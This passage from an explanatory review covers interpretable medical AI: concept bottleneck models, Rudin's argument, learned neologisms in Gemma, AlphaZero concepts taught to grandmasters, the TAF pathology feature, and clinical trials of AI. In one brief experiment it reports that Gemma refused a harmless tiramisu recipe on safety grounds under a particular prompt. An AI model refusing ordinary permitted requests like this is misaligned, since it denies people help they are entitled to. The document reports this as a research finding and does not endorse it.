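| Blue-white veil | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Irregular dots | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Constant | | | −3 | −3 |
| **Total** | | | **1.6** | **−1.1** |
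| **Probability of melanoma** | | | **83%** | **25%** |

The dermatologist looks at the raised centre and sees that the "veil" is glare from the lens. Setting the veil's value to 0 lowers the probability to 25%. The two-sign rule that Chanda and colleagues used would also give a different result, because only one sign is left.

The dermatologist still can't tell why g predicted a veil, since g is as opaque as any other network. But a dermatologist can now check g's output by looking at the photograph.

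Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two functions:

- **Independent:** g learns from images with labelled concepts, and f learns separately from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's outputs, so it can adapt to g's mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

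A small λ gives the concept labels little influence, and at zero the model becomes an ordinary network.

They tested the design on knee X-rays, using ten signs such as bone spurs to predict a four-level grade of arthritis. The typical error was 0.42 of a grade for the joint and sequential models and 0.44 for an ordinary network. When identifying 200 bird species from photographs, the ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint model 19.9% and the other two about 24%.

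Replacing two of the predicted knee signs with their recorded true values, mostly one radiologist's readings, cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with a λ of 0.01, the corrections made the grades slightly less accurate, because the model's concept values no longer matched the real signs well.

Koh and colleagues also looked for the same knee signs in the ordinary network after training, much as a TCAV user would. The average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 in the bottleneck models. A developer who knows in advance which concepts doctors will want should therefore train the model on them.

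### When corrections help

Those corrections were simulated and always right. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested bottleneck models on 705 members of the public in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They randomly gave each person no help, the model's answer alone, the answer with its concepts, or the answer with concepts that the person could change. In the first of two studies, people sorted emails into genuine and fraudulent, and the model was right 80% of the time. People were right 76% of the time without help and 81% when they saw only the model's answer. Those who also saw the concepts were right 83% of the time, whether or not they could change them, but neither group did reliably better than people who saw only the answer.

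The concepts were most useful on emails that the model got wrong, where people who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. In a second study, participants had to tell two species of sparrow apart. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that the benefits depend on people finding the task difficult, identifying the concepts easily, and actively using the controls. Dermoscopy is difficult, but its concepts are often not easy to identify, since dermatologists themselves disagree about whether a pigment network is atypical.

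Correcting a concept accurately can make a model's results worse if the concepts depend on each other. *TRACE* (2026) describes a bottleneck model that judges how a brain tumor is responding to treatment. Correcting the most influential concepts first improved its results sharply. But when the researchers corrected concepts in random order, the results fell below those of the uncorrected model after more than two corrections. For example, if a doctor corrects a tumor's size but not its percentage growth, the two values contradict each other.

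### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

The case for building concepts in rests largely on Rudin (2018), who argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read. If a surrogate model used to explain the original matched it perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. If the surrogate matches it in 90% of cases, it gives a wrong account of the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

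Even a surrogate that closely matches the original model can mislead, as the melanoma surrogate does by leaving out rulers. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal record.

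People usually defend opaque models as more accurate, and Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth. A machine-learning program found three rules that predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three.

On records from one Florida county, these rules were as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

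Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data and improve the predictions much more. One resulting proposal is to ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well.

Both examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as age and previous offences. For images, Rudin claims only that developers can build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy. A bottleneck model partly meets the demand. The weighted sum in the melanoma example is certain to be faithful because it is the model's real calculation, but g remains a black box. The argument also doesn't require a field's existing vocabulary. Rudin recommends scoring systems that add up points for unlike facts, which Kovalerchuk and colleagues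 would probably call quasi-explanations.

Bottlenecks may also make models rely less on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the test pictures wrong. The best bottleneck models did better but still got 48% wrong. Many species share a feature such as a black wing, so each feature appeared against many backgrounds, and the background was a poor clue to it. Bottlenecks might likewise reduce a model's reliance on rulers if rulers are more closely associated with melanoma than with any single sign.

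### Accuracy and the price of labels

Rudin admits that readable models take more computing and more expertise to build. For bottleneck models, labelling takes the most work, because experts normally have to mark every sign on every training image.

Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) tried to reduce that work in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*. They labelled the signs for only some of the patients and told the model how often each sign occurs in malignant and in benign lesions. On the unlabelled patients, training pushed the model's average predictions towards those frequencies. The frequencies also set the starting weights of f. These are the c-statistics with 10% of patients labelled:

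| Lesions | Signs, ordinary bottleneck | Signs, with frequencies | Diagnosis, with frequencies | Diagnosis after simulated corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.619 | 0.741 | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.650 | 0.787 | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| Lung nodules | 0.597 | 0.642 | 0.764 | 0.903 |

The diagnoses were about as accurate as those of a network with no bottleneck, so the objection about accuracy mostly doesn't apply here. The saving in labels is harder to judge, because the frequencies came from annotations of the training patients, which aren't included in the 10%. When Ma and Gilhuijs used general radiological knowledge instead, the breast models recognised signs slightly less well (by about 0.03) and the lung model about equally well, which suggests that much of the saving is real.

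Averaged over the settings with few or no labels, the ordinary bottleneck model diagnosed breast masses with a c-statistic of 0.82 but recognised their signs with a c-statistic of only 0.585, not far above chance. Its concept values must have carried information beyond the signs they were named after, a problem called concept leakage. *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode* (2026) investigates what such values contain in heart ultrasound.

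Machines can label concepts cheaply, at about $0.14 each with the language model GPT-4.1, according to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026). Machine labelling isn't good enough yet for cancer images. Ma and Gilhuijs found that, without further training, models trained on mammograms or CT scans with their reports recognised the signs of tumors no better than chance.

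Good accuracy with machine-made labels doesn't prove that the concepts matter, either. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used random strings of letters as "concepts" and still classified over 85% of everyday pictures correctly. The models they criticise calculate each concept value as a weighted sum, then calculate the answer as a weighted sum of those values. These two steps are equivalent to a single weighted sum, so training can make them match an ordinary classifier whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues fix this by adding a non-linear step before the concepts. A developer who reports that a bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy should therefore also report the accuracy with nonsense names.

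### A vocabulary taken from radiology reports

Hospitals' radiology reports already contain millions of expert descriptions of images. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) used such reports in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*. They trained a network to match CT scans with reports from 38,317 patients, and a language model split the reports into 376,194 short observations. Their system describes a new scan by how well it matches each observation. Linear models then use that description to predict 221 diagnoses recorded in patients' health records. The average c-statistic was 0.709, against 0.662 for CT-CLIP, an earlier system.

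Wu and colleagues then checked which observations each linear model's weights matched most closely. A phrase about calcium in the aorta and the heart's arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Arteries calcify with age, so these models may largely have been estimating how old and ill a patient was. The phrase is correct radiological language, but a radiologist can see that it isn't evidence of a urinary infection.

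Next, clinicians wrote rules for which observations could count as evidence for each diagnosis. A language model had extracted these observations from the wording radiologists used in their routine work. For 135 of the 221 diagnoses, no observation qualified. For the other 86, the researchers retrained the linear models on only the permitted observations, and the average c-statistic rose from 0.741 to 0.751.

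The collapsing sums are a problem here too, so the improvement in readability may be only apparent. The network summarises each scan in 768 numbers, and the typical restricted list had 1,744 observations. A list that long could in principle pass on everything in the 768 numbers, including the patient's age, labelled as clinical observations. The result for hypovolemia (too little blood volume) is better evidence, because its list had only 56 observations, too few to pass on everything, and the c-statistic still rose from 0.708 to 0.730. Wu and colleagues caution that their study does not show that a misleading signal was used or removed in any individual patient.

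### Questions that clinicians and an AI agent wrote together

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) involved clinicians much earlier in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*. An AI agent reads clinical notes, proposes yes-or-no questions about the patient, answers them from the notes and keeps the few whose answers, combined in a weighted sum, best predict the outcome. A team of clinicians and data scientists reviews the questions and changes the agent's instructions or the data, and the agent starts again. Each round took the team one to two hours.

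Their first model used five questions to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury.

| Round | What the team noticed | What it changed | c-statistic after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | 0.92 |
| 2 | "Brain bleed" was a predictor, but doctors learn of a bleed from the scan | Removed children who already had scan results | 0.90 |
| 3 | A normal score on a coma scale raised the predicted risk | Required each weight to have the medically expected sign | 0.90 |
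| 4 | The model did much worse at one of two hospitals | Gave both hospitals equal weight | 0.91 |

The last change raised the c-statistic at the weaker hospital from 0.71 to 0.80. PECARN, the most widely used rule for this decision in emergency departments, reached 0.75 on the same notes. The new model also did better than PECARN when Feng and colleagues set both to catch the same share of injuries. Its final questions covered loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and normal gait.

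The first round produced the worst model, even though it scored highest. "Brain bleed" is a valid clinical term, and a model that used it would also have scored well on similar records. The team caught the error because the model had only five questions and a clinician read them. The third change is more debatable. It would have removed the pneumonia rule about asthma, but it would also remove any true finding that contradicts what doctors expect.

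The second model used ten questions to predict kidney injury after surgery. At first the agent considered only the patient's characteristics, because its instructions mentioned nothing else. When the team told it to consider the type of operation too, the c-statistic rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The team then asked for definitions, because two doctors might answer a vague question differently. "Tachycardia", for example, became a heart rate above 100 beats per minute, or palpitations. The c-statistic rose again, to 0.73. On patients from a later period, however, it was 0.77 without the definitions and 0.76 with them, so they may not have made the predictions any better. They do specify what counts as a fast heart rate, whereas the dermoscopic explanation left "atypical" undefined.

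## The case for new words for what models have learned

The AI agent that Feng and colleagues used had to phrase every pattern it found as a plain English question, so a pattern with no English name could enter the model only if the agent could describe it in other words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that models contain many such patterns and that people will have to coin words for them.

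Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and even those that both seem to share probably differ. Their example of a machine's concept comes from a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues suppose that it was prompted by some general pattern on the board that nobody has yet worked out.

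Hewitt and colleagues also worry that familiar labels can mislead. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single activation in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name tends to make readers assume that the activation rises for everything people mean by sentiment and for nothing else. Hewitt and colleagues would call it "sentiment" with a small *m* for machine, as a reminder that someone still has to find out how it differs from what people mean by the word.

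Kovalerchuk and colleagues had a similar worry about the mast in the boat picture, but they propose using only the field's own concepts, which Hewitt and colleagues think are part of the problem.

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that larger models will make new words unnecessary by coming to share our concepts. They argue that meaningless changes to a prompt can still alter a model's answer drastically, and that a system that outperforms people probably relies on things people don't know.

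This argument for new words is about language models, and applying it to clinicians is a further step. People type words into a language model, so they can use a new word to control the model as well as to describe it. A dermatologist only reads the melanoma model's output, so a new word would have to be worth learning only as a description.

### Adding a word without changing the model

A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, which it then processes using its weights. Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to Gemma, an open language model from Google, and trained only that word's embedding.

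One of their new words, about length, replaced "ensure" in prompts such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words". Each training prompt came with one answer that met the limit and one that didn't. Training adjusted the new word's embedding to make the first answer more likely and the second less likely. It left Gemma's weights unchanged, so Gemma behaves exactly as before without the new word. On the test questions, Gemma never met the length limits with the ordinary word "ensure", but often did with the new one.

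A second word was used to request variety. Gemma tended to choose 5 or 7 when told to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a target picked at random. Using the word made its guesses much more varied.

Both words help people tell the model what they want. Only the third experiment used a word to learn something about the model, which is what explanation requires. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between the best and the worst. When prompted for answers that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma produced answers that averaged 3.8 out of 5 on its own scoring, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". Asked for a tiramisu recipe, it gave an effusive one under the first prompt and refused on safety grounds under the second. This suggests that Gemma rates lavish answers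 highly and refusals poorly, which existing words can already describe.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked the model, Gemma, what its new words meant. They trained one word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. The list included "lack", which looked like a mistake. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

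The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym. They check a description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. This tests whether the description steers a model, but not whether it helps a person. A doctor who read that a word meant "lack" would not guess that it meant "brief". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about both papers, cautions that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

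### Whether a long description fails or is only clumsy

One objection to new words is that existing words can often describe a new idea, only at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this in their first paper. They accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but say the description could be long and cumbersome. They compare this to describing a house every time instead of saying "house", which would also rule out combinations such as "houseboat". This is an argument about convenience, and it is much weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

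The second paper has relevant data. The researchers trained seven new words, each on 2,100 examples of one kind of answer. They gave Gemma a questionnaire about each word and had a stronger model condense the replies into a description. They then measured how far the word, the description and the best one-word synonym each moved Gemma from its usual behaviour (0%) towards that of the training examples (100%).

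| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overuses the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **39%** |

The single synonyms mostly failed, but the descriptions did nearly as well as the new words. The new words' higher average comes entirely from the row for answers that overuse "like". Without that row, the descriptions average 92% and the new words 90%. English can also express that concept, as the table shows, but Gemma's replies and the summary of them left it out.

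However, a high score doesn't prove that a description means the same as the word. The description of the wrong answers included instructions for Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies are wrong, but they aren't what a person would understand by an incorrect answer.

These results also can't reveal a concept that English lacks, because the researchers produced the training examples from instructions in English. A better candidate, from another experiment in the same paper, is the concept of an answer that is more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. An engineer can define this concept in a sentence, but the sentence doesn't help anyone recognise such an answer. Gemma produced one 67% of the time when the prompt contained a new word for the concept, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. The researchers didn't try a long description,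 so the experiment doesn't settle whether a new word is needed. It does suggest that defining a concept and recognising it are different problems, and clinicians need to be able to recognise it.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People cannot absorb a model's embedding directly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to use examples to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any person.

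They extracted the concepts as follows:

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, and collected positions where the two preferred different moves. These positions probably call for something that AlphaZero learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered.
3. They searched one layer's activations for a direction that separated the chosen line from the worse ones.

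In symbols, the third step finds the direction *v* that minimises

‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every move *t*.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after move *t* of the chosen line and of a worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero. The resulting vector resembles a concept activation vector, except that nobody has to think of the concept and collect examples of it first.

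Most of these directions were useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for teachability and then for novelty. To test whether a concept could be taught, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the concept's direction more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving less than 2% of the original concepts.

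The pupils were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
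| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

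*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a less successful case, in which the concept involved playing for space despite being a pawn behind. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but rejected it in a later one because the opponent could try to hold on to the extra pawn.

The grandmasters' overall improvement is encouraging, but the study had no control group. The final puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think grandmasters look for unusual moves anyway. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped to separate these explanations.

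The study is stronger evidence that machines have unfamiliar concepts than that people need new words for them. The grandmasters never saw a name for any concept. After seeing the solution to the bishop puzzle, the grandmaster explained why it was strong in ordinary chess terms, such as the weakness that the pawn move created. It was harder to find one description that fit all the puzzles for a concept. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. Few players could find the right move from that phrase, but nobody tested whether a page of careful description would have taught the grandmasters as much as the puzzles did.

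### A pattern in colon cancer

The closest medical parallel began with a network that predicts how long patients with colorectal cancer will survive. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, 2021) trained it on microscope slides from 3,652 cases at a university hospital in Graz, Austria. Its c-statistics for five-year survival were 0.70 and 0.69 on two further groups of patients from Graz.

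Nine facts that doctors already record, such as the patient's age and how far the tumor has spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. To find out what else mattered, the researchers used a second network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups of similar appearance. Together, the amounts of these groups in a patient's slides explained 73% of the variation in one set of patients and 80% in the other.

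The group with the highest predicted risk showed small clumps of abnormal tumor cells close to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named this pattern the tumor adipose feature (TAF), since "adipose" is the medical term for fat. The amount of TAF alone predicted five-year survival with c-statistics of 0.66 and 0.68, almost as well as the whole network. Five people then judged whether each of 200 patches contained TAF and were right 87% to 95.5% of the time. The two pathologists scored slightly lower than the three non-pathologists, so recognizing TAF in a patch apparently doesn't take years of training.

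Pathologists, though, have to judge whole slides, not patches cut out by a program. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested two pathologists on whole slides from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy. The pathologists studied example images, discussed them and practised on old cases. They then graded each patient's slides separately, using an ordinary microscope and without knowing which patients had died.

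| Amount of TAF | Patients | Death rate compared with no TAF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 1 |
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 |

These rates allow for the stage of the cancer. Only widespread TAF was associated with a higher risk, and the true figure could plausibly be from 1.23 to 2.85. The result for deaths from colorectal cancer itself is less certain because there were only 36.

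The pathologists chose the same one of the four grades in 72% of cases. On the question that mattered for survival, whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90%. Some of that agreement is luck, since most patients don't have widespread TAF and two people who usually answer "no" will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

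Here κ was 0.69, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about two thirds of cases. L'Imperio and colleagues point out that pathologists often agree less on established signs. Earlier studies using standard slides found κ values of only 0.23 to 0.28 for cancer cells in blood or lymph vessels, a sign pathologists routinely look for.

TAF is a new term, but its definition uses only concepts pathologists already had words for: tumor cells, fat and closeness. They could have combined these without a model.

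In the same year that Wulczyn and colleagues published TAF, a group of pathologists reported a "very similar but not identical" sign they had found by eye, according to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*. The sign, SARIFA, requires tumor cells to touch fat cells, with no scar-like tissue or inflammation in between.

Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared TAF with SARIFA. Of 175 published patches with TAF, 117 (67%) also showed SARIFA, and none of 125 patches without TAF did. Among 138 cancers in which tumor and fat did not touch, survival was not clearly shorter for the 45 patients with TAF than for the rest. The link with survival may therefore depend on direct contact, which would make the pathologists' definition better than the computer's,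 but the comparison could easily have missed a real difference because the group was so small.

Other research also points to contact between tumor and fat. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* reports that machine-learned tissue features, one of which resembles TAF, were associated with spread to the lymph nodes in patients outside the original dataset. A meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, concludes that direct contact predicts worse outcomes in colorectal cancer, but every study it included was retrospective. In 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue sign discovered by deep learning that pathologists used routinely.

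### What a new term should show before clinicians use it

Clinicians should be able to recognise what a new term refers to and agree on when it applies. MELD became a medical term partly because anyone with the same blood results gets the same score. The term should also predict outcomes better than doctors can from what they already record. Both should hold at hospitals that had no part in discovering it.

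Poor recognition also weakens prediction. Suppose a quarter of patients have some feature, and 40% of them die within five years, compared with 20% of everyone else. If pathologists classify 90% of each group correctly, about 35% of the patients they mark as having the feature will die within five years, compared with 21% of the rest. If they classify only 70% correctly, the rates are 29% and 23%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14 and then to 6, so a sign that a computer measures precisely may be of little use to people who judge it by eye.

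The style of lettering on the COVID-19 X-rays would have passed all of these tests except the one at other hospitals.

TAF has made a good start on all three. It predicted survival in Austria and then in Italy, but the two Italian pathologists had trained together and agreed on a common way of grading. The next step would be to give written guidelines to pathologists at several other hospitals and have them grade new patients before anyone knows the outcomes.

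Even if a term passes these tests, it may not help a doctor choose a treatment. The asthma rule might have passed them all, since other hospitals probably also gave asthma patients with pneumonia extra care. Doctors have to decide which patients with stage II colon cancer should have chemotherapy after surgery. Widespread TAF may identify patients who are more likely to die, but only a trial can show whether chemotherapy helps them.

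## The case for proving that a model works instead of explaining it

A trial could show that chemotherapy helps patients with widespread TAF even if nobody knew why tumor cells near fat are dangerous. Some philosophers and doctors want hospitals to judge machine-learning models in the same way, by testing whether they work. They agree with Kovalerchuk and colleagues that mistakes in medicine can seriously harm patients, but conclude that models need better tests, whatever terms people use to explain them.

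### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019. Structural engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to explain why it will stand, but doctors understand the body much less completely. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise moods, they still weren't sure why it helped. London adds that a doctor's judgment often rests on associations the doctor can't explain.

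Medical explanations have also been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more than the tumor, because they thought taking out more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people developed cancer and died more often than the comparison group.

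These failures are the strongest part of London's case. Surgeons justified radical mastectomy in their own terms, and the reasoning fitted what they believed about cancer. A model that recommended the operation for the same reason would have satisfied most of them. An explanation in a field's own terms can only be checked against the field's existing beliefs, and in medicine some of those are wrong.

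London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that their benefits make up for any loss of accuracy. The alternative resembles the way regulators treat drugs. Developers would test a model on data from varied settings, then compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals would use it only for tasks on which it had passed these tests, and would keep auditing it.

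London also interprets the story of the pneumonia patients with asthma differently. A model trained on deaths under the usual care could properly be used to identify patients who needed more than that care, but not those who would be safe at home, because that depends on what would happen without the usual care.

This explains the fault well, but somebody still has to notice that the two questions differ. The doctors noticed the problem by reading one rule. A trial of the model's advice would have revealed it only after some asthma patients had gone home and become dangerously ill.

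### Reassurance about a single patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that existing methods are unlikely to deliver what people expect from them when a doctor is deciding about one patient, including justified trust, insight into the decision and protection against bias. A doctor who sees a sensible-looking explanation may feel reassured whether or not the prediction is right. Boris Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, because the opaque model still makes the decision and the doctor only has the impression of understanding it better.

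Kovalerchuk and colleagues could accept much of this objection, since they reject heat maps for a similar reason. The objection is weaker when the model is itself a short list of rules, because the doctor then reads the actual calculation. But it still applies when a separate program produces the explanation, even in perfect clinical language. If the network was responding to a ruler in the photo, such an explanation might mention a blue-white veil, and it may do more harm than a coloured patch would because it may reassure a dermatologist more.

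McCoy, Brenna and Chen (2021) point out in *Believing in black boxes* that well-validated treatments and human judgment are often hard to explain too. They conclude that an explanation is valuable only as a means to other things, such as better performance and trust. If explanations are a means to better decisions, the dispute is partly practical, and researchers can vary the explanation in an experiment to see whether decisions improve.

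### How far a model resembles a drug

The comparison with drugs is weakest in assuming that the product stays the same after the trial. Every tablet of aspirin contains the same molecule, and a manufacturer who changes the molecule has a new drug to test. A model's answer depends on its software, the machine that produced the image and how local staff use both, and any of these can change while the product keeps its name.

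In mammography, for example, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of Transpara, a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, on past images from Norway's screening programme. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. A large Swedish trial had used the older version to assign two radiologists to mammograms that scored 10 and one to the rest. Under that rule, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms for 12.9% of these cancers with the older version and 6.5% with the newer one. The update looks like an improvement, but the trial tested the older version.

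Patients also differ between hospitals. This affects drugs too, since doctors often prescribe them to people who are older or sicker than those in the trials. But a model may also depend on something with no biological role, as the COVID-19 networks did on the style of the side markers. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote therefore treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work elsewhere, or harder for doctors to make good decisions with it.

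The word "validation" can also hide a difference in method. A drug trial randomly assigns patients to the drug or to a comparison, so that the groups are otherwise similar, and then counts recoveries or deaths. Validating a model often means running it on old records and comparing its answers with the recorded diagnoses. That measures accuracy but doesn't show whether patients do better when doctors have the model.

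Researchers can test a new version of a model on last year's images, as the Norwegian comparison did, whereas they can't test a new drug on last year's patients. They can also rerun the model with the images' contrast changed or the side markers removed. Such tests can't replace a trial, but they can show whether a change is large enough to need one.

### Trials in real clinics

The Swedish trial, MASAI, provides some of the strongest evidence for medical AI so far. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with Transpara. The results below come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

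| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women called back for more tests, first 80,033 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives, first 80,033 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, full trial | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings, and one more cancer was found for about every 700 women screened. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the position paper cites as a sign of real benefit.

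Interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next, are a better test of whether screening missed something important. They were 12% less common with AI, which could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure, and it did. Interval cancers affected fewer than 2 in 1,000 women, so a 12% fall means only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000, while screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000. Most of those extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening, or never. The trial can't yet show how many lives the earlier detection saves.

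It also doesn't settle whether one reader was enough for any particular woman whose mammogram scored below 10. Women in her group did no worse on average. But in the Norwegian data, more than half of interval cancers followed mammograms that had scored below 10 on both versions of the software, so a low score doesn't rule out cancer.

A Kenyan trial had a more disappointing result. Pkhakadze (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care* that an AI system for supporting clinical decisions did not improve on standard care. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that whole groups, rather than single patients, were randomly assigned to have the system or not. Doctors are scarce in this setting, so clinical officers with a three-year diploma see many of the patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Language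 models had done well on written cases, sometimes better than clinicians, so only a trial could show the lack of benefit.

The result confirms that a capable model may not help patients, which is why London wants trials. But a negative result alone doesn't show whether the advice was poor, the staff ignored good advice, or the patients would have recovered anyway. The result also complicates the case for explanation, because the system was built on a language model that gives its advice in ordinary clinical language, and familiar words were evidently not enough to help patients.

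Other philosophers have argued that London's phrase "lethal prejudice" could apply to insisting on the more accurate model, because a model's accuracy is not the same as its effect on patients. If doctors make better use of a readable model, it may do more for patients than a more accurate one that they can't read. Only a trial comparing the two could settle this, so the objection supports London's method, even though these philosophers disagree with London about the likely result.

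Trial evidence that a medical AI model works is rare. Only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA had links to registered prospective trials (Shroff, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*). Researchers had evaluated three of them on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. A hospital that decided today to rely on proof instead of explanation would usually have no proof, and no explanation either.

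### Microsoft's simulated patients

The most striking recent results come from simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study published in *Science* on 22 October. The company's system, MAI-DxO, starts with a short description of a patient and must ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. A second AI model holds the rest of the case file and releases information only on request. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of medical experts to organise its work.

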